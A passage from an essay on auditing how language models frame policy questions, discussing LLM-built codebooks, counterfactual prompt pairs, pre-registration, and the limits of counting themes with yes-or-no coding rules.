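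A grader can also count the wrong thing consistently. Kunjar and colleagues had a language model develop its own codebook from the mpox articles. Its frame "Global health cooperation" looked much like the human frame "Global relations", but it was about obstacles to healthcare around the world, while the human frame covered arguments both for cooperation and for putting national interests first. When the same model applied similar-looking frames from the two codebooks, it labelled articles differently. Matching names are therefore poor evidence that two audits have measured the same frame.

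### Changing the question

The count can't show whether Model A introduces the frame or repeats it from the question's wording. To test this, the auditor can use counterfactual prompt pairs, such as "Would it be wise to admit fewer immigrants?" and "Would it be fair to admit fewer immigrants?", with similar pairs for other policies.

Suppose that changing "wise" to "fair" lowers the rate from 60 to 55 per cent in Model A and from 40 to 15 per cent in Model B. If these changes hold across enough pairs, Model B's framing mostly follows the question's wording, whereas Model A often answers even questions about fairness as if evidence could settle them. This would be more interesting than the 21-point gap, and a developer could act on it, though it wouldn't explain how Model A came to answer this way.

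The auditor should write down the expected result before collecting the answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues pre-registered such a prediction in their experiment on political wording. They had written the statements in some of their multiple-choice pairs independently, so they interpreted the difference as one in agreement, not as a pure change in stance. The same caution applies to any pair that differs in more than one way.

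### Does the sequence mix incompatible philosophies?

In the sequence above, the reflexive analysis supports an interpretation of particular answers, and the count supports a claim about how often people who follow a written rule apply a label. Braun and Clarke could object that the auditor first treats meaning as something a reader produces and then counts it as if it didn't depend on the reader. This would be incoherent if the auditor used the count to prove the interpretation correct, but here the two stages support separate claims.

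The objection is stronger if the later stages influence the earlier ones. An analyst who knows that every theme must become a rule may start looking for themes that are easy to count, such as "mentions wages" rather than "harm as a grievance". Analysts can partly guard against this by finishing the reflexive analysis and writing it up before drafting any rules, and by publishing the themes that nobody managed to turn into rules.

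Kunjar and colleagues openly changed their standard between stages. Their coders were supposed to look beyond the surface of the text while developing the frames, but then to count only frames that were explicitly present and ignore connotations they had inferred. This is a reasonable way to get consistent labels, but the count covers only the more obvious cases of each frame.

### What a rule leaves out

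A yes-or-no rule doesn't record how strongly an answer expresses a theme. Answer A presents evidence as something that would "help settle" the question, while another answer might present immigration policy as purely a matter for economists. Both would score 1. A scale could capture some of this difference, but it would lead to more disagreement between coders.

Coding rules also miss how the parts of an answer fit together. An answer might describe a conflict between citizens' and migrants' claims for three sentences and then recommend more research, as if research could resolve it. An analyst would quote that shift as especially revealing. When the codes are counted, however, the answer receives one for conflicting claims and another for missing evidence, so it looks like a balanced mixture of the two. The auditor could add a rule for this combination, but only after somebody had noticed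 it.

The most serious loss is that the rule no longer changes. The rival reading of Answer A, "experts displace voters", arose because another analyst read the same sentences with different concerns. A grader that applies the evidence rule to a million answers will never produce such a reading. If a new version of the model presented every dispute as a misunderstanding between well-meaning people instead of recommending better data, the grader would record only a lower count, and the developer might report an improvement. Somebody would have to read a sample of the new answers without the codebook to find out what had replaced the old frame.
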